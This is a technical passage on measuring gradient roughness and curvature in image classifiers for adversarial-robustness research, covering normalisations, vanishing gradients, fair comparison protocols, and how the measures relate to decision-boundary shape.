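If two wrong classes have logits 1 and 0, their weights are in the ratio 73 to 27. Multiplying the logits by ten puts more than 99.99% of the weight on the first class, which turns the gradient towards that class even though the decision boundary has not moved.

The score margin avoids this problem because multiplying the logits by a positive constant changes only the length of its gradient. The gradient still jumps wherever a different wrong class becomes the runner-up. The same multiplication leaves the gradient of Croce and Hein's DLR loss unchanged.

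### Four normalisations

Each way of normalising also discards something else. The table uses made-up numbers for two classifiers at three attack iterations. The raw gradients at the noisy copies have mean lengths of 5, 4 and 4 for classifier A, and 0.5, 0.375 and 0.3125 for classifier B.

| Normalisation of the smoothed gradient's length | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 |
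| Divide by its own length | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Divide by the mean length of the raw gradients | 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Divide by the value at step 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1, 0.75, 0.63 |
| Rescale the range over the run to 0–1 | 1, 0.33, 0 | 1, 0.33, 0 |

Yue and colleagues divided $G$ by its length. This leaves only its direction, which is useful for checking whether the gradient turns between iterations.

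Dividing the length of the smoothed gradient by the mean length of the raw gradients gives the length ratio $q$. In this example, $q$ shows the main difference between the classifiers, which is that A's gradients agree less and less as the attack proceeds, while B's still agree just as well, even though they become shorter. The ratio does not measure how steep the loss is.

Dividing by the value at step 0 keeps the relative change over the run but removes the starting level. The result also depends heavily on the first gradient, which is often tiny under cross-entropy because the classifier is confident about the unaltered image. In the linear example, the final values would be about 7 and 500 million.

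Rescaling by the range is the most misleading of the four. It gives A and B identical curves, although A lost three quarters of its length and B lost three eighths. It would also turn a nearly constant sequence such as 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 into 1, 0.5, 0. Of the four, only $q$ measures how well the gradients around each image agree.

### Gradients that vanish

None of these divisions works if the gradient is zero. In the linear example with $a = 100$, the gradient's length should be about $10^{-84}$. The usual single-precision format can't represent a number that small, so the computed gradient is exactly zero.

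Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 classifier. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, so 100 iterations of PGD achieved very little. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work much better.

Programmers often add a tiny constant to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Here, that would give a value of 0 when the gradient vanishes, which would look like complete disagreement between the copies.

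Gradients that have almost vanished are a bigger problem because they can point the wrong way. When $p_y$ is extremely close to 1, the computer may round it to exactly 1, which removes the true class's term from the gradient but can leave the terms for the wrong classes. Normalising then scales this faulty gradient to the same length as any other, so its length no longer indicates that it is unreliable.

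Leaving out the affected images creates a different bias, since they are the ones the classifier is most confident about. It's better to repair the calculation. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* suggests higher numerical precision, though only as a temporary fix because the logits keep growing. If rounding affects just the loss and its derivatives with respect to the logits, only that part needs the extra precision. If the gradient becomes too small further back in the network, the whole backward pass needs it too.

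The other remedy is to multiply the logits by

$$s(z) = \min\left(1,\; \frac{20}{\max_{j,k}(z_j - z_k)}\right)$$

before computing the cross-entropy loss. This shrinks them only if the largest gap between any two logits exceeds 20. With this loss, PGD can attack images on which the ordinary version fails. The result also stops depending on the scale of the logits once the cap applies, since multiplying them all by ten makes $s(z)$ ten times smaller. Below the cap, the usual dependence remains. The share of gradients that are zero or nearly zero is worth reporting at every iteration, whichever remedy a study uses.

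### Setting up a fair comparison

Two classifiers should be compared on the same test images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes an image only if every system under comparison classifies it correctly before the attack. This rule favours easy images, but it still leaves plenty to test. For example, Durgule's three classifiers had accuracies of 91.6%, 86.0% and 84.4% on 10,000 test images, so at least 6,206 of those images must have been classified correctly by all three.

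The loss, attack limit, step size, $m$, $\sigma$ and pixel units should also match. Pixel units matter because many networks begin by rescaling the pixel values. Yue and colleagues, for instance, subtracted 0.481 and divided by 0.239. Noise with the same $\sigma$ is about four times weaker if it is added after this rescaling than before it.

Even then, the two classifiers may be at different stages of the attack. An undefended classifier often fails within a step or two. By iteration ten, its gradients come from the far side of the boundary, while a defended classifier's may still come from the near side. Recording the score margin with each reading shows this difference and makes it possible to compare images at the same stage, such as those just about to cross. Dropping images once the attack succeeds leaves only the ones that are hardest to attack, so it doesn't solve the problem.

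The attack path is harder to match. If each classifier gets its own attack, the two sets of altered images differ, and each attack moves towards regions where its own classifier's loss is steep. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) treats PGD as a "gradient tracer" for this reason. Its experiments add extra dimensions to each image and hold them constant during training. Nothing in training then prevents the loss from rising sharply along these dimensions, and the paper hypothesises that PGD will put almost all of its perturbation into them. A gradient that measures as rough along a classifier's own attack path may therefore reflect a few unusual directions.

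Using one path for both classifiers keeps the positions the same, but an attack designed for one classifier may be little more than noise to the other. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a multi-step attack designed on a DenseNet-121 fooled a VGG-13 network 58.7% of the time, while one designed on the VGG-13 fooled the DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. This problem particularly affects comparisons between defended and undefended networks. Wang and colleagues found that attacks can transfer poorly between a robust and a non-robust network even if both have the same architecture.

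Measuring both classifiers on both paths is more informative and gives four curves. If one classifier is smoother on both paths, the difference probably comes from the classifiers. If each is rougher on its own path, the attack paths are a more likely explanation.

Both classifiers process the same images, so the analysis should start from the difference between their readings on each image. If $d_n$ is this difference for image $n$, a 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is

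$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 0.2 for each classifier and a correlation of 0.6 over 1,000 images. The paired interval is ±0.011. Treating the two sets of readings as unrelated would widen it to ±0.018.

The thirty readings from one attack are not independent, so a researcher can get an interval for the whole curve by resampling the images at random many times, keeping all of an image's iterations together. Durgule's error bands show the standard deviation between images, which is much larger than the uncertainty in the mean. With 3,000 images, a standard deviation of 0.2 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.004.

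Such an interval applies only to the networks in the comparison. A claim about a training method requires several networks trained by that method from different random starts, each counted as one observation. Durgule used three random starts, enough to notice a large inconsistency but too few to estimate the variation precisely.

### Defences that preprocess or use randomness

For a defence that alters the image first, the gradient should cover the whole system. If $r$ is the preprocessing and $u = r(x)$ is the image that reaches the network, the chain rule gives

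$$\nabla_x L = J_r(x)^\top \,\nabla_u L(u),$$

where the Jacobian $J_r(x)$ contains the derivatives of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel. Without it, the measurement describes only the network behind the defence.

When Yue and colleagues compared the G-filter with other defences, they designed the attack on the network alone, filtered the resulting images, and then computed the smoothed gradient at the filtered images. The 47.5% accuracy and the short path in the plot both come from this attack. When they later rewrote the filter as a differentiable network and took gradients through it, FGSM and PGD succeeded and the gain in robustness disappeared.

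The noise should also be added before the preprocessing. For example, a filter that replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 block reduces the standard deviation of independent noise by a factor of three, so noise with $\sigma = 0.02$ at the original image reaches the network with a standard deviation of about 0.007. Adding the noise after the filter would test the network at three times that scale.

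Some preprocessing has no useful derivative. For example, rounding pixel values to 3 bits gives a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so $q$ and $R$ are undefined. The usual workaround is to compute the gradient as if the preprocessing left the image unchanged. Wang and colleagues consider this ineffective against purifiers based on diffusion models, which reconstruct an image in many small denoising steps. When researchers use such a substitute for the true derivative, the smoothness they measure is partly that of the substitute.

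For a randomised defence, the measurement must also separate variation between positions from variation between runs. To do this, we can run the defence $n$ times at each of the $m$ noisy copies and normalise every gradient to length 1. Let $c_{\text{same}}$ be the average cosine between different runs at the same copy, and $c_{\text{diff}}$ the average cosine between runs at different copies. The defence's randomness lowers both, but a change of position lowers only $c_{\text{diff}}$. If the randomness is independent from run to run, the ratio

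$$\frac{c_{\text{diff}}}{c_{\text{same}}}$$

measures how well the copies would agree if we could average the randomness away.

Suppose $c_{\text{same}}$ is 0.40 and $c_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.36. The ratio $c_{\text{diff}}/c_{\text{same}}$ is 0.9, so nearly all the disagreement comes from the defence's randomness. If $c_{\text{diff}}$ were 0.08, the ratio would be 0.2 and the underlying loss would be rough. With only one run per copy, a researcher could measure only $c_{\text{diff}}$ and might mistake 0.36 for a sign of a rough loss. The ratio is unreliable when $c_{\text{same}}$ is close to zero, and only more runs will help.

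Eustratiadis and colleagues found that attacks are more effective when they average gradients over both repeated runs at the same image and nearby images. One of the defences they attacked was parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside the network's layers. Under 10-step PGD on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 50.6% without averaging, 49.1% with averaging over 16 runs at the same image, 48.7% with averaging over 16 nearby images, and 34.8% with both. The combined attack used 256 gradients per step, so part of its advantage may come from the larger sample. Averaging over 32 samples of only one kind was still less effective than the combination.

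### How far the gradient turns between steps

A simpler curve needs no noisy copies. Durgule computed the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive attack iterations,

$$s^t = \frac{g^t \cdot g^{t+1}}{\lVert g^t \rVert_2 \, \lVert g^{t+1} \rVert_2},$$

where $g^t$ is the gradient at $x^t$ itself. It is 1 if the direction stays the same, 0 if the two gradients are perpendicular and −1 if the direction reverses. It costs almost nothing, because PGD computes these gradients anyway. While $R$ and $q$ describe a neighbourhood around each image, this measure covers only the line of travel.

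The value depends strongly on the step size. Before any projection, a sign step of size $\alpha$ moves an image with $d$ pixel values a distance of $\alpha\sqrt{d}$. In Durgule's main comparison, with $\alpha = 0.025$ and 784 pixels, this distance is 0.7. In Yue and colleagues' attack it is 0.038, about one eighteenth as far. The gradient can change direction much more over the longer distance, so cosines from the two attacks would not be comparable.

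On the rippled loss $L(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$, the result can depend on the step size. Starting from $x = 0$, steps of 0.126 match the spacing of the ripples, so the slope is 6 every time and the cosine is always 1, as it would be without the ripples. With steps of half that size, the slope alternates between 6 and −4, the cosine is always −1, and the attack moves back and forth between the same two points. A cosine of −1 can also occur on a loss without ripples, when a fixed step keeps overshooting a single smooth peak.

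The sign operation also complicates the comparison, because it moves every pixel by the same amount however small its derivative. For example, the gradients (10, 0.1, 0.1) and (10, −0.1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.9996, but the corresponding moves, (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), have a cosine of −0.33. Because the two values can differ this much, it's important to state whether the cosine compares gradients or moves.

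Projection affects the later part of the curve. In Durgule's attack each step was a quarter of the limit, so a pixel whose derivative kept the same sign would reach the limit within eight of the 20 steps and then stay there. If every pixel is stuck at its limit, the image stops changing and the cosine is exactly 1, however rough the surrounding loss is. Plotting the distance moved at each step alongside the cosine shows when this happens.

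Auto-PGD is a poor choice for this measurement because it halves its step size at different times for different classifiers. Each time, it also returns to the best image so far, which creates a jump in the path.

The cosine between successive smoothed gradients, $\hat G^t \cdot \hat G^{t+1}$, is less sensitive to small ripples, but chance lowers it when $m$ is small. If all gradients have the same length and the average cosine between noisy copies is $c$, two independent averages taken at the same image have an expected cosine of about

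$$\frac{c}{\frac{1}{m} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)c}.$$

For $c = 0.1$, this cosine is 0.53 with ten copies and 0.99 with 1,000. With ten copies, the smoothed gradient would appear to turn by almost 60 degrees even if the attack had not moved. Reusing the same ten noise draws at every iteration removes most of this effect if the steps are short compared with the ripples in the loss.

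## Which other measures describe how rough a gradient is?

The statistics $R$, $c$ and $q$ all compare gradients at noisy copies of an image. Other measures depend on how long the gradient is, how well it predicts the loss, or how fast it changes. A classifier can therefore look smooth by one measure and rough by another.

The rippled loss $L(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ makes the differences easy to see. The examples below start at $x = 0$, where its slope is 6. The straight line $L(x) = 6x$ is a useful comparison because it has the same slope there but no ripples.

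### The size of the gradient

The simplest measure is the gradient's length at the image itself, $\lVert \nabla_x L(x) \rVert_2$, which takes one gradient computation. It can't detect roughness, since it is 6 for both the rippled loss and the straight line.

For an ℓ∞ attack, the sum of the absolute derivatives is more useful, because multiplying it by $\varepsilon$ predicts how far the attack can move the score. In *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) measured this sum for the score margin on 100 handwritten-digit images. It averaged about 500 for an undefended network and 50 for an adversarially trained one. If those gradients stayed constant, moving every pixel value by 0.01 could lower the margin by 5 in the undefended network and by 0.5 in the adversarially trained one.

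The Jacobian norm measures the same thing for all the logits together. Its Frobenius version is the square root of the sum of all the squared derivatives. Its spectral version is, to a first approximation, the largest change in the logits per unit of distance. Both normally require one backward pass per class. They also share a weakness, because adding the same function of the image to every logit changes the Jacobian but not the probabilities or labels. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) used gradients of the loss for a similar reason in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*.

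A Lipschitz constant extends the idea to a neighbourhood. It is an upper limit on how much a function can change per unit of change in its input. For the loss within a distance $r$ of an image, the smallest such limit is

$$K_r(x) = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le r} \lVert \nabla_x L(x+\delta) \rVert_2 .$$

A small $K_r$ limits how much the slope can vary, but a large one may come from steepness alone. At $x = 0$, $K_r$ is 6 at every radius for both the rippled loss and the straight line. $K_r$ is also hard to compute. A search underestimates it if it misses the steepest point. Multiplying the layers' constants together gives a safe upper limit, but often a very loose one, since ten layers with a constant of 2 each already give 1,024.

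*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) defines a cheaper measure, local sensitivity, which needs no gradients:

$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x) - p(x+\xi) \rVert_1 .$$

$S$ is the average change in the class probabilities under noise, and high confidence can reduce it almost to zero. For the two-class linear classifier with a gradient length of 5 and a margin of 2, noise with $\sigma = 0.02$ gives $S \approx 0.017$. Multiplying both logits by ten reduces $S$ to about $5 \times 10^{-9}$, although the decision boundary does not move.

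### The direction of nearby gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ changes each pixel value by a uniformly random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. They defined gradient alignment as the average of this cosine, and GradAlign is their training penalty for keeping it high.

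Measuring the cosine takes two gradients per image. Training with it is slower because it requires differentiating the gradient itself. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported a threefold slowdown compared with plain FGSM training. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports tests in which training took 3.0 hours with GradAlign and 0.9 hours with FGSM from a random start.

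This cosine is closely related to $c$. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the random point is about 1.0 away from a CIFAR-10 image, and noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.02$ are about 1.1 away. But $c$ compares the copies with each other, and two copies are about 1.4 times as far apart as either is from the image. If agreement depends mainly on distance, the cosine at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ should roughly match $c$ at $\sigma = 0.013$.

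When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the training data, while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting.

The same thing happened in a network with only one layer of four filters, which was small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified noise, so a little noise switched many of its ReLU units on. For a single filter whose units all have output weights of the same size, the cosine is

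$$\frac{n_{\text{both}}}{\sqrt{n_x\, n_{x+\eta}}},$$

where $n_x$ and $n_{x+\eta}$ count the units active at each point and $n_{\text{both}}$ counts those active at both. If 4 units are active at the image and 50 at the noisy point, including the original 4, the cosine is only 0.28. Setting the noisy filter to zero raised the small network's alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Before training, the ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85. Its gradients were far less shattered than those Balduzzi and colleagues found in deep plain networks, probably because a ResNet has skip connections and the two points are very close together.

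The cosine ignores changes in the gradient's length. On the rippled loss, points within 0.03 of zero have slopes between 1.4 and 6. These are all positive, so the cosine is 1, just as on the straight line. If the noise ranges up to 0.06, some slopes are negative and the average cosine falls to 0.18.

### How well the gradient predicts the loss

If the gradient were constant, it would predict the loss at every nearby point exactly. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, used the worst error in this prediction as a measure of roughness:

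$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x) \big| .$$

For the rippled loss, the slope at zero predicts a rise of 0.18 over a distance of 0.03. The actual rise is 0.13, so this local-linearity error is 0.05. On the straight line it is zero. The error also limits what an attack can achieve, because no perturbation within the limit can change the loss by more than

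$$|\delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x).$$

The drawback of this measure is that it requires a search for the worst point. Qin and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD per image, and if the search misses that point, the loss looks straighter than it is. According to You and Lee, a 2024 training method called ELLE reduces the computation by using the curvature of the loss.

Qin and colleagues measured $\gamma$ during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It was around 10 in networks trained with one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 in those trained with four or more. But $\gamma$ can be large even when the logits are perfectly linear, because cross-entropy is itself curved. Suppose an attack on a linear classifier lowers its margin from 2 to −2. The loss rises by 2.0, but the linear estimate from the gradient is 0.48, so the error is 1.5. Multiplying both logits by ten raises the error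 to 20. Applying the same formula to the score margin instead of the loss gives zero in both cases.

### Second derivatives

The Hessian matrix contains the full curvature at a point, or how the gradient changes with a small move in any direction:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, this matrix has more than nine million entries, so researchers usually summarise it by its largest eigenvalue, which gives the curvature in the direction that bends upward most sharply. To compare training methods, You and Lee averaged this eigenvalue over 1,000 test images.

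Starting with a random direction $z$ and repeatedly replacing it with $Hz$, rescaled to length 1, usually converges on the direction with the strongest curvature, upward or downward. This doesn't require computing the whole matrix, and each product takes only about as much compute as a few gradients.

The Hessian is seriously limited here because it describes only an infinitely small neighbourhood. The second derivative of the rippled loss is $-250\sin(50x)$. Its magnitude reaches 250 at the crests and troughs of the ripples but is zero at $x = 0$, halfway between a trough and a crest.

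Moosavi-Dezfooli, Uesato and colleagues, in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, therefore compared gradients a finite distance apart:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h}.$$

If $z$ has length 1, the step $h$ is the distance over which the change in gradient is measured. They wanted to capture changes over the distances that matter to an attack, since very local changes might be irrelevant. On the rippled loss, the estimate at $x = 0$ is about −6 for $h = 0.001$ and −155 for $h = 0.03$. It is zero again at $h = 0.126$, the spacing of the ripples. A curvature value is therefore hard to interpret without $h$, just as a smoothed gradient is without $\sigma$.

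Measuring curvature along a single direction takes only two gradients, but it can miss the direction where curvature is highest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the direction using the signs of the gradient, because the gradient tends to point towards high curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and the top eigenvector was 0.43 before they fine-tuned a network on adversarial examples and 0.90 afterwards. A test along the gradient might therefore miss more of the curvature in the undefended network and understate the difference between the two networks.

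### Kinks in ReLU networks

A ReLU unit has a slope of either 0 or 1. As long as the same units stay active, every logit in a standard ReLU network is a linear function of the pixel values, so its second derivatives are zero. These derivatives are undefined only at the kinks, where a unit switches on or off, and an image almost never lies exactly on one.

However, a finite step can cross a kink. For example, $f(x) = 3\max(0,\, x - 0.01)$ is flat up to 0.01 and then rises with a slope of 3. At $x = 0$, the second derivative is zero, and so is the finite-difference estimate with $h = 0.005$. With $h = 0.02$, the slope changes from 0 to 3, and the estimate is $3/0.02 = 150$.

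The cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network does have second derivatives, because the softmax is curved. Away from the kinks, its Hessian is

$$H = J^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)\, J,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits and $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. Everything in this formula comes from a single point, so the exact eigenvalue contains no information about kinks nearby. It can fall simply because the classifier is more confident.

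Many researchers replace ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, $\log(1+e^{\beta x})/\beta$, which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Its second derivative peaks at $\beta/4$ and nearly vanishes beyond a few multiples of $1/\beta$ from the kink. Srinivas and colleagues used $\beta = 1000$ to imitate ReLU in their baseline. At that value, the second derivative peaks at 250 and the peak is only a few thousandths wide, so the Hessian depends heavily on which units happen to be near the kink.

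### Curvature divided by gradient length

Multiplying a loss by ten makes its Hessian ten times larger without making it any less straight. Srinivas and colleagues removed this effect by dividing by the length of the gradient:

$$C(x) = \frac{\lVert H \rVert_2}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x) \rVert_2 + \tau}.$$

Here $\lVert H \rVert_2$ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, and $\tau$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Over short distances, $C$ limits the relative change in the gradient:

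$$\frac{\lVert \nabla_x L(x+\delta) - \nabla_x L(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x) \rVert_2} \lesssim C(x)\,\lVert \delta \rVert_2 .$$

With $C = 50$, for example, a move of 0.01 can change the gradient by about half its length.

Dividing the Hessian norm by gradient length can reverse how two models rank on curvature. Srinivas and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a penalty on gradient length and another with their low-curvature method. The model trained with the gradient penalty had a smaller average Hessian norm (777 against 1,144), but its gradients were also much shorter (8.9 against 22.0), so its normalised curvature was higher (89 against 70).

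The ratio also varied less between sets of images. In an ordinary network, the gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, but the average normalised curvature differed by only about 3%. The linear classifier suggests why. If we multiply its logits by $a$ and ignore $\tau$, the ratio is

$$C = a\,\lVert w \rVert_2\, p_y ,$$

and $p_y$ is close to 1 for every image that the classifier labels correctly with confidence.

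Rescaling the logits changes normalised curvature, although rescaling the loss does not. At a margin of 2, the same formula gives a $C$ of 4.4 for $a = 1$ and 50 for $a = 10$, even though the boundary is flat in both cases.

It is also related to $c$, the average cosine between gradients at noisy copies. For small $\sigma$, the gradient at a noisy copy is roughly $g + \sigma H z$, where $g$ is the gradient at the image and $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. If the curvature is spread over many directions, this gives

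$$c \approx \frac{1}{1 + \big(\sigma \lVert H \rVert_F / \lVert g \rVert_2\big)^2},$$

with $\lVert H \rVert_F$ for the Frobenius norm of the Hessian. A ratio $\lVert H \rVert_F / \lVert g \rVert_2$ of 50 and $\sigma = 0.02$ give $c \approx 0.5$. The approximation fails when the curvature runs along the gradient, because the gradient then changes its length but keeps its direction. In the linear classifier every gradient points the same way, so $c$ is 1 even when $C$ is 50.

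### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the curvature of the boundary itself. Let $F$ be the difference between two logits, so that the boundary is the surface $F = 0$, and let $n$ be the unit vector along $\nabla F$. A standard formula takes the eigenvalues of

$$\frac{P H_F P}{\lVert \nabla F \rVert_2}, \qquad P = I - n n^\top,$$

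where $H_F$ is the Hessian of $F$ and $P$ removes movement perpendicular to the boundary. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant changes nothing, and for a linear classifier every value is zero. The method requires a point on the boundary and a network with second derivatives, so Paiton and colleagues used a smoother alternative to ReLU.

They also derived their own formula and reported that the one above gives wrong answers for spheres. But the errors in their test equal $1/(dr)$ for a sphere of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions, which is exactly the error you get from including one extra eigenvalue in the average, the zero that belongs to the direction $n$. The older formula is correct once we leave that zero out.

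*The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) proposes measuring how fast derivatives grow from one order to the next. The curvature rate is the slope of $\log \lVert D^n L \rVert$ plotted against $n$, usually for the first four derivatives. On the rippled loss, each differentiation multiplies the ripples' height by 50, so $\lambda$ is about $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$. Much shallower ripples with the same spacing would grow just as fast, so $\lambda$ depends more on the ripples' spacing than on their height.

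Its values are hard to compare between tasks. Poschl found that accurate networks had a $\lambda$ of about 1.5 to 2 on Two Moons, a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, but about −3 on handwritten digits. The values also depend on the number of derivatives used. On Two Moons, using three, four or five gave 1.39, 1.63 and 1.82.

### Gradients of different classes

Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis*, stayed at one image and varied the label. They computed the loss gradient for each possible class, kept only the signs, and took the cosine between every pair:

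$$s_i = \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, i)\big), \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{s_i \cdot s_j}{\lVert s_i \rVert_2 \lVert s_j \rVert_2}.$$

This measure requires one gradient per class, so ten for CIFAR-10 and a hundred for CIFAR-100. On correctly classified images, the gradients for the classes that the network did not predict tended to align. They aligned less on adversarial examples and unfamiliar images, and Schwinn and colleagues used this difference to detect both.

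Much of this pattern could come from confidence alone. Suppose ten logits have mutually perpendicular gradients of equal length. When the classifier is nearly certain, the loss gradients for any two other classes have a cosine of 0.5 before taking signs, because both contain the predicted class's gradient. When all ten classes are equally likely, the cosine is −0.11. A linear classifier could show this whole range, so class-gradient similarity is a poor measure of roughness.

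### Slices through the loss

A two-dimensional slice shows the loss along two chosen directions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$V(i, j) = L(x + i\alpha + j\beta).$$

You and Lee computed the loss on a 50 × 50 grid reaching 8/255 along the gradient and along a random direction. This takes 2,500 evaluations of the network per image. Researchers mostly judge plots of these losses by eye, but the highest loss minus the lowest gives a simple measure of spread.

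This spread mixes slope with roughness. Within 0.03 of zero, the rippled loss varies by 0.26 and the straight line by 0.36, so the straight line looks rougher. Subtracting the best-fitting plane before measuring the spread would fix this. The measure would still miss directions outside the slice, and a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular harmful one.

A slice of the loss surface can also look flat where the network is confident. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a ten-class network has nine equal wrong logits. Raising its score margin from −1 to 2 lowers the cross-entropy loss from 3.2 to 0.8, but raising it from 5 to 8 lowers the loss by only about 0.06. They plotted the score margin instead, which also shows where the decision boundary is.

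### Multiplying the loss by ten

The next table compares several of these measures on the rippled loss, the same loss multiplied by ten, and the straight line. It leaves out minus signs.

| Measure at $x = 0$ | Rippled loss | Rippled loss × 10 | Straight line $6x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| Local Lipschitz constant, radius 0.03 | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| Gradient alignment, noise up to 0.03 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
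| Gradient alignment, noise up to 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Local-linearity error, radius 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second derivative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest second derivative anywhere | 250 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Finite-difference curvature, step 0.03 | 155 | 1,550 | 0 |
| Finite-difference curvature ÷ slope | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| Spread of loss values, radius 0.03 | 0.26 | 2.6 | 0.36 |

Gradient alignment over the longer distance and the finite-difference curvature divided by the slope are the only measures that distinguish the ripples from the line and are unaffected by the factor of ten. The second derivative at zero is also unaffected by the factor of ten, but only because it does not detect the ripples.

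The last table compares all the gradient-based measures with the smoothed gradient $G$. Its fourth column concerns the scale of the loss. Rescaling the logits is a stricter test than rescaling the loss, and normalised curvature and class-gradient similarity both fail it.

| Measure | What it detects | Over what distance | Changes if the loss is ten times larger? | Nearest relation to the smoothed gradient |
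|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length, Jacobian norm | Size | One point | Yes | Length of $G$ as $\sigma$ approaches 0 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | Largest size | Radius $r$ | Yes | Upper limit on the length of $G$ if all copies lie within $r$ |
| Gradient alignment | Direction | Up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel value | No | Close to $c$ at a slightly smaller $\sigma$ |
| Local-linearity error | Change, at the worst point | Up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel value | Yes | A worst case, where $R$ and $q$ use averages |
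| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Change | Infinitely small | Yes | How fast gradients at the copies spread as $\sigma$ grows from 0 |
| Finite-difference curvature | Change | Step $h$ | Yes | Difference between two of the raw gradients that $G$ averages |
| Normalised curvature | Change relative to size | Infinitely small | No | Often predicts $c$ at small $\sigma$ |
| Boundary curvature | Bending of the boundary | One boundary point | No | None |
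| Curvature rate | Growth of higher derivatives | Infinitely small | No | Suggests how large $\sigma$ must be to remove the ripples |
| Class-gradient similarity | Direction, between classes | One point | No | None |
| Spread over a slice | Size and change | The chosen grid | Yes | Blurring the loss usually reduces it |

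## Does a smooth gradient mean a simple decision boundary?

On the decision boundary itself, the gradient and the boundary's shape are tied together exactly. Let $F$ be the score margin between the true class and one other class, so that the boundary between them is the set of points where $F = 0$. Now imagine a point that moves along the boundary at unit speed in the direction $t$. Since $F$ stays at zero the whole way, its rate of change is zero too:

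$$\nabla F \cdot t = 0.$$

This is true for every direction along the boundary, so the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary. Differentiating again gives

$$t^\top \nabla^2 F\, t + \nabla F \cdot a = 0,$$

where $a$ is the moving point's acceleration. The part of $a$ that points along the gradient is the rate at which the boundary bends. This gives the earlier formula for boundary curvature, here for a single direction $t$ and up to sign:

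$$\kappa(t) = \frac{t^\top \nabla^2 F\, t}{\lVert \nabla F \rVert_2}.$$

If the margin gradient keeps the same direction all along a stretch of decision boundary, that stretch is flat. The gradient's length can vary without affecting the shape. On a circular boundary of radius 0.5, which has a curvature of 2, a step of 0.1 along the boundary turns the gradient by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees.

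### A straight boundary with erratic gradients

Most measurements start at an image some distance from the decision boundary. The gradient there is perpendicular to the surface of points with the same margin as the image, and this surface can have a very different shape from the boundary.

To see how different, multiply $F$ by any function $g$ that is positive everywhere. No label changes, so the boundary stays where it is, but the gradient becomes

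$$\nabla (gF) = g\,\nabla F + F\,\nabla g.$$

The second term is zero on the boundary and grows with the margin, and $g$ can be as rough as we like. In *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) use the simplest case, a constant $g$, to argue that penalising the size of a classifier's output may not change its boundary.

For a concrete example, take two pixels $x$ and $y$ and the margin

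$$F = x\,(2 + \sin 50y).$$

The bracket in $x(2 + \sin 50y)$ is never less than 1, so the boundary is the straight line $x = 0$. The gradient is $(2 + \sin 50y,\; 50x\cos 50y)$. On the boundary it always points in the same direction. At a distance of 0.1 it turns by up to 71 degrees to either side as $y$ changes, and at a distance of 0.01 by up to 16 degrees.

The erratic gradient also makes the distance formula from the linear case inaccurate. At the point $(0.1, 0)$, dividing the margin by the gradient length gives 0.037, but the boundary is 0.1 away. DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly jumps to where this formula places the boundary, would move only 0.014 towards the boundary on its first step and 0.034 parallel to it.

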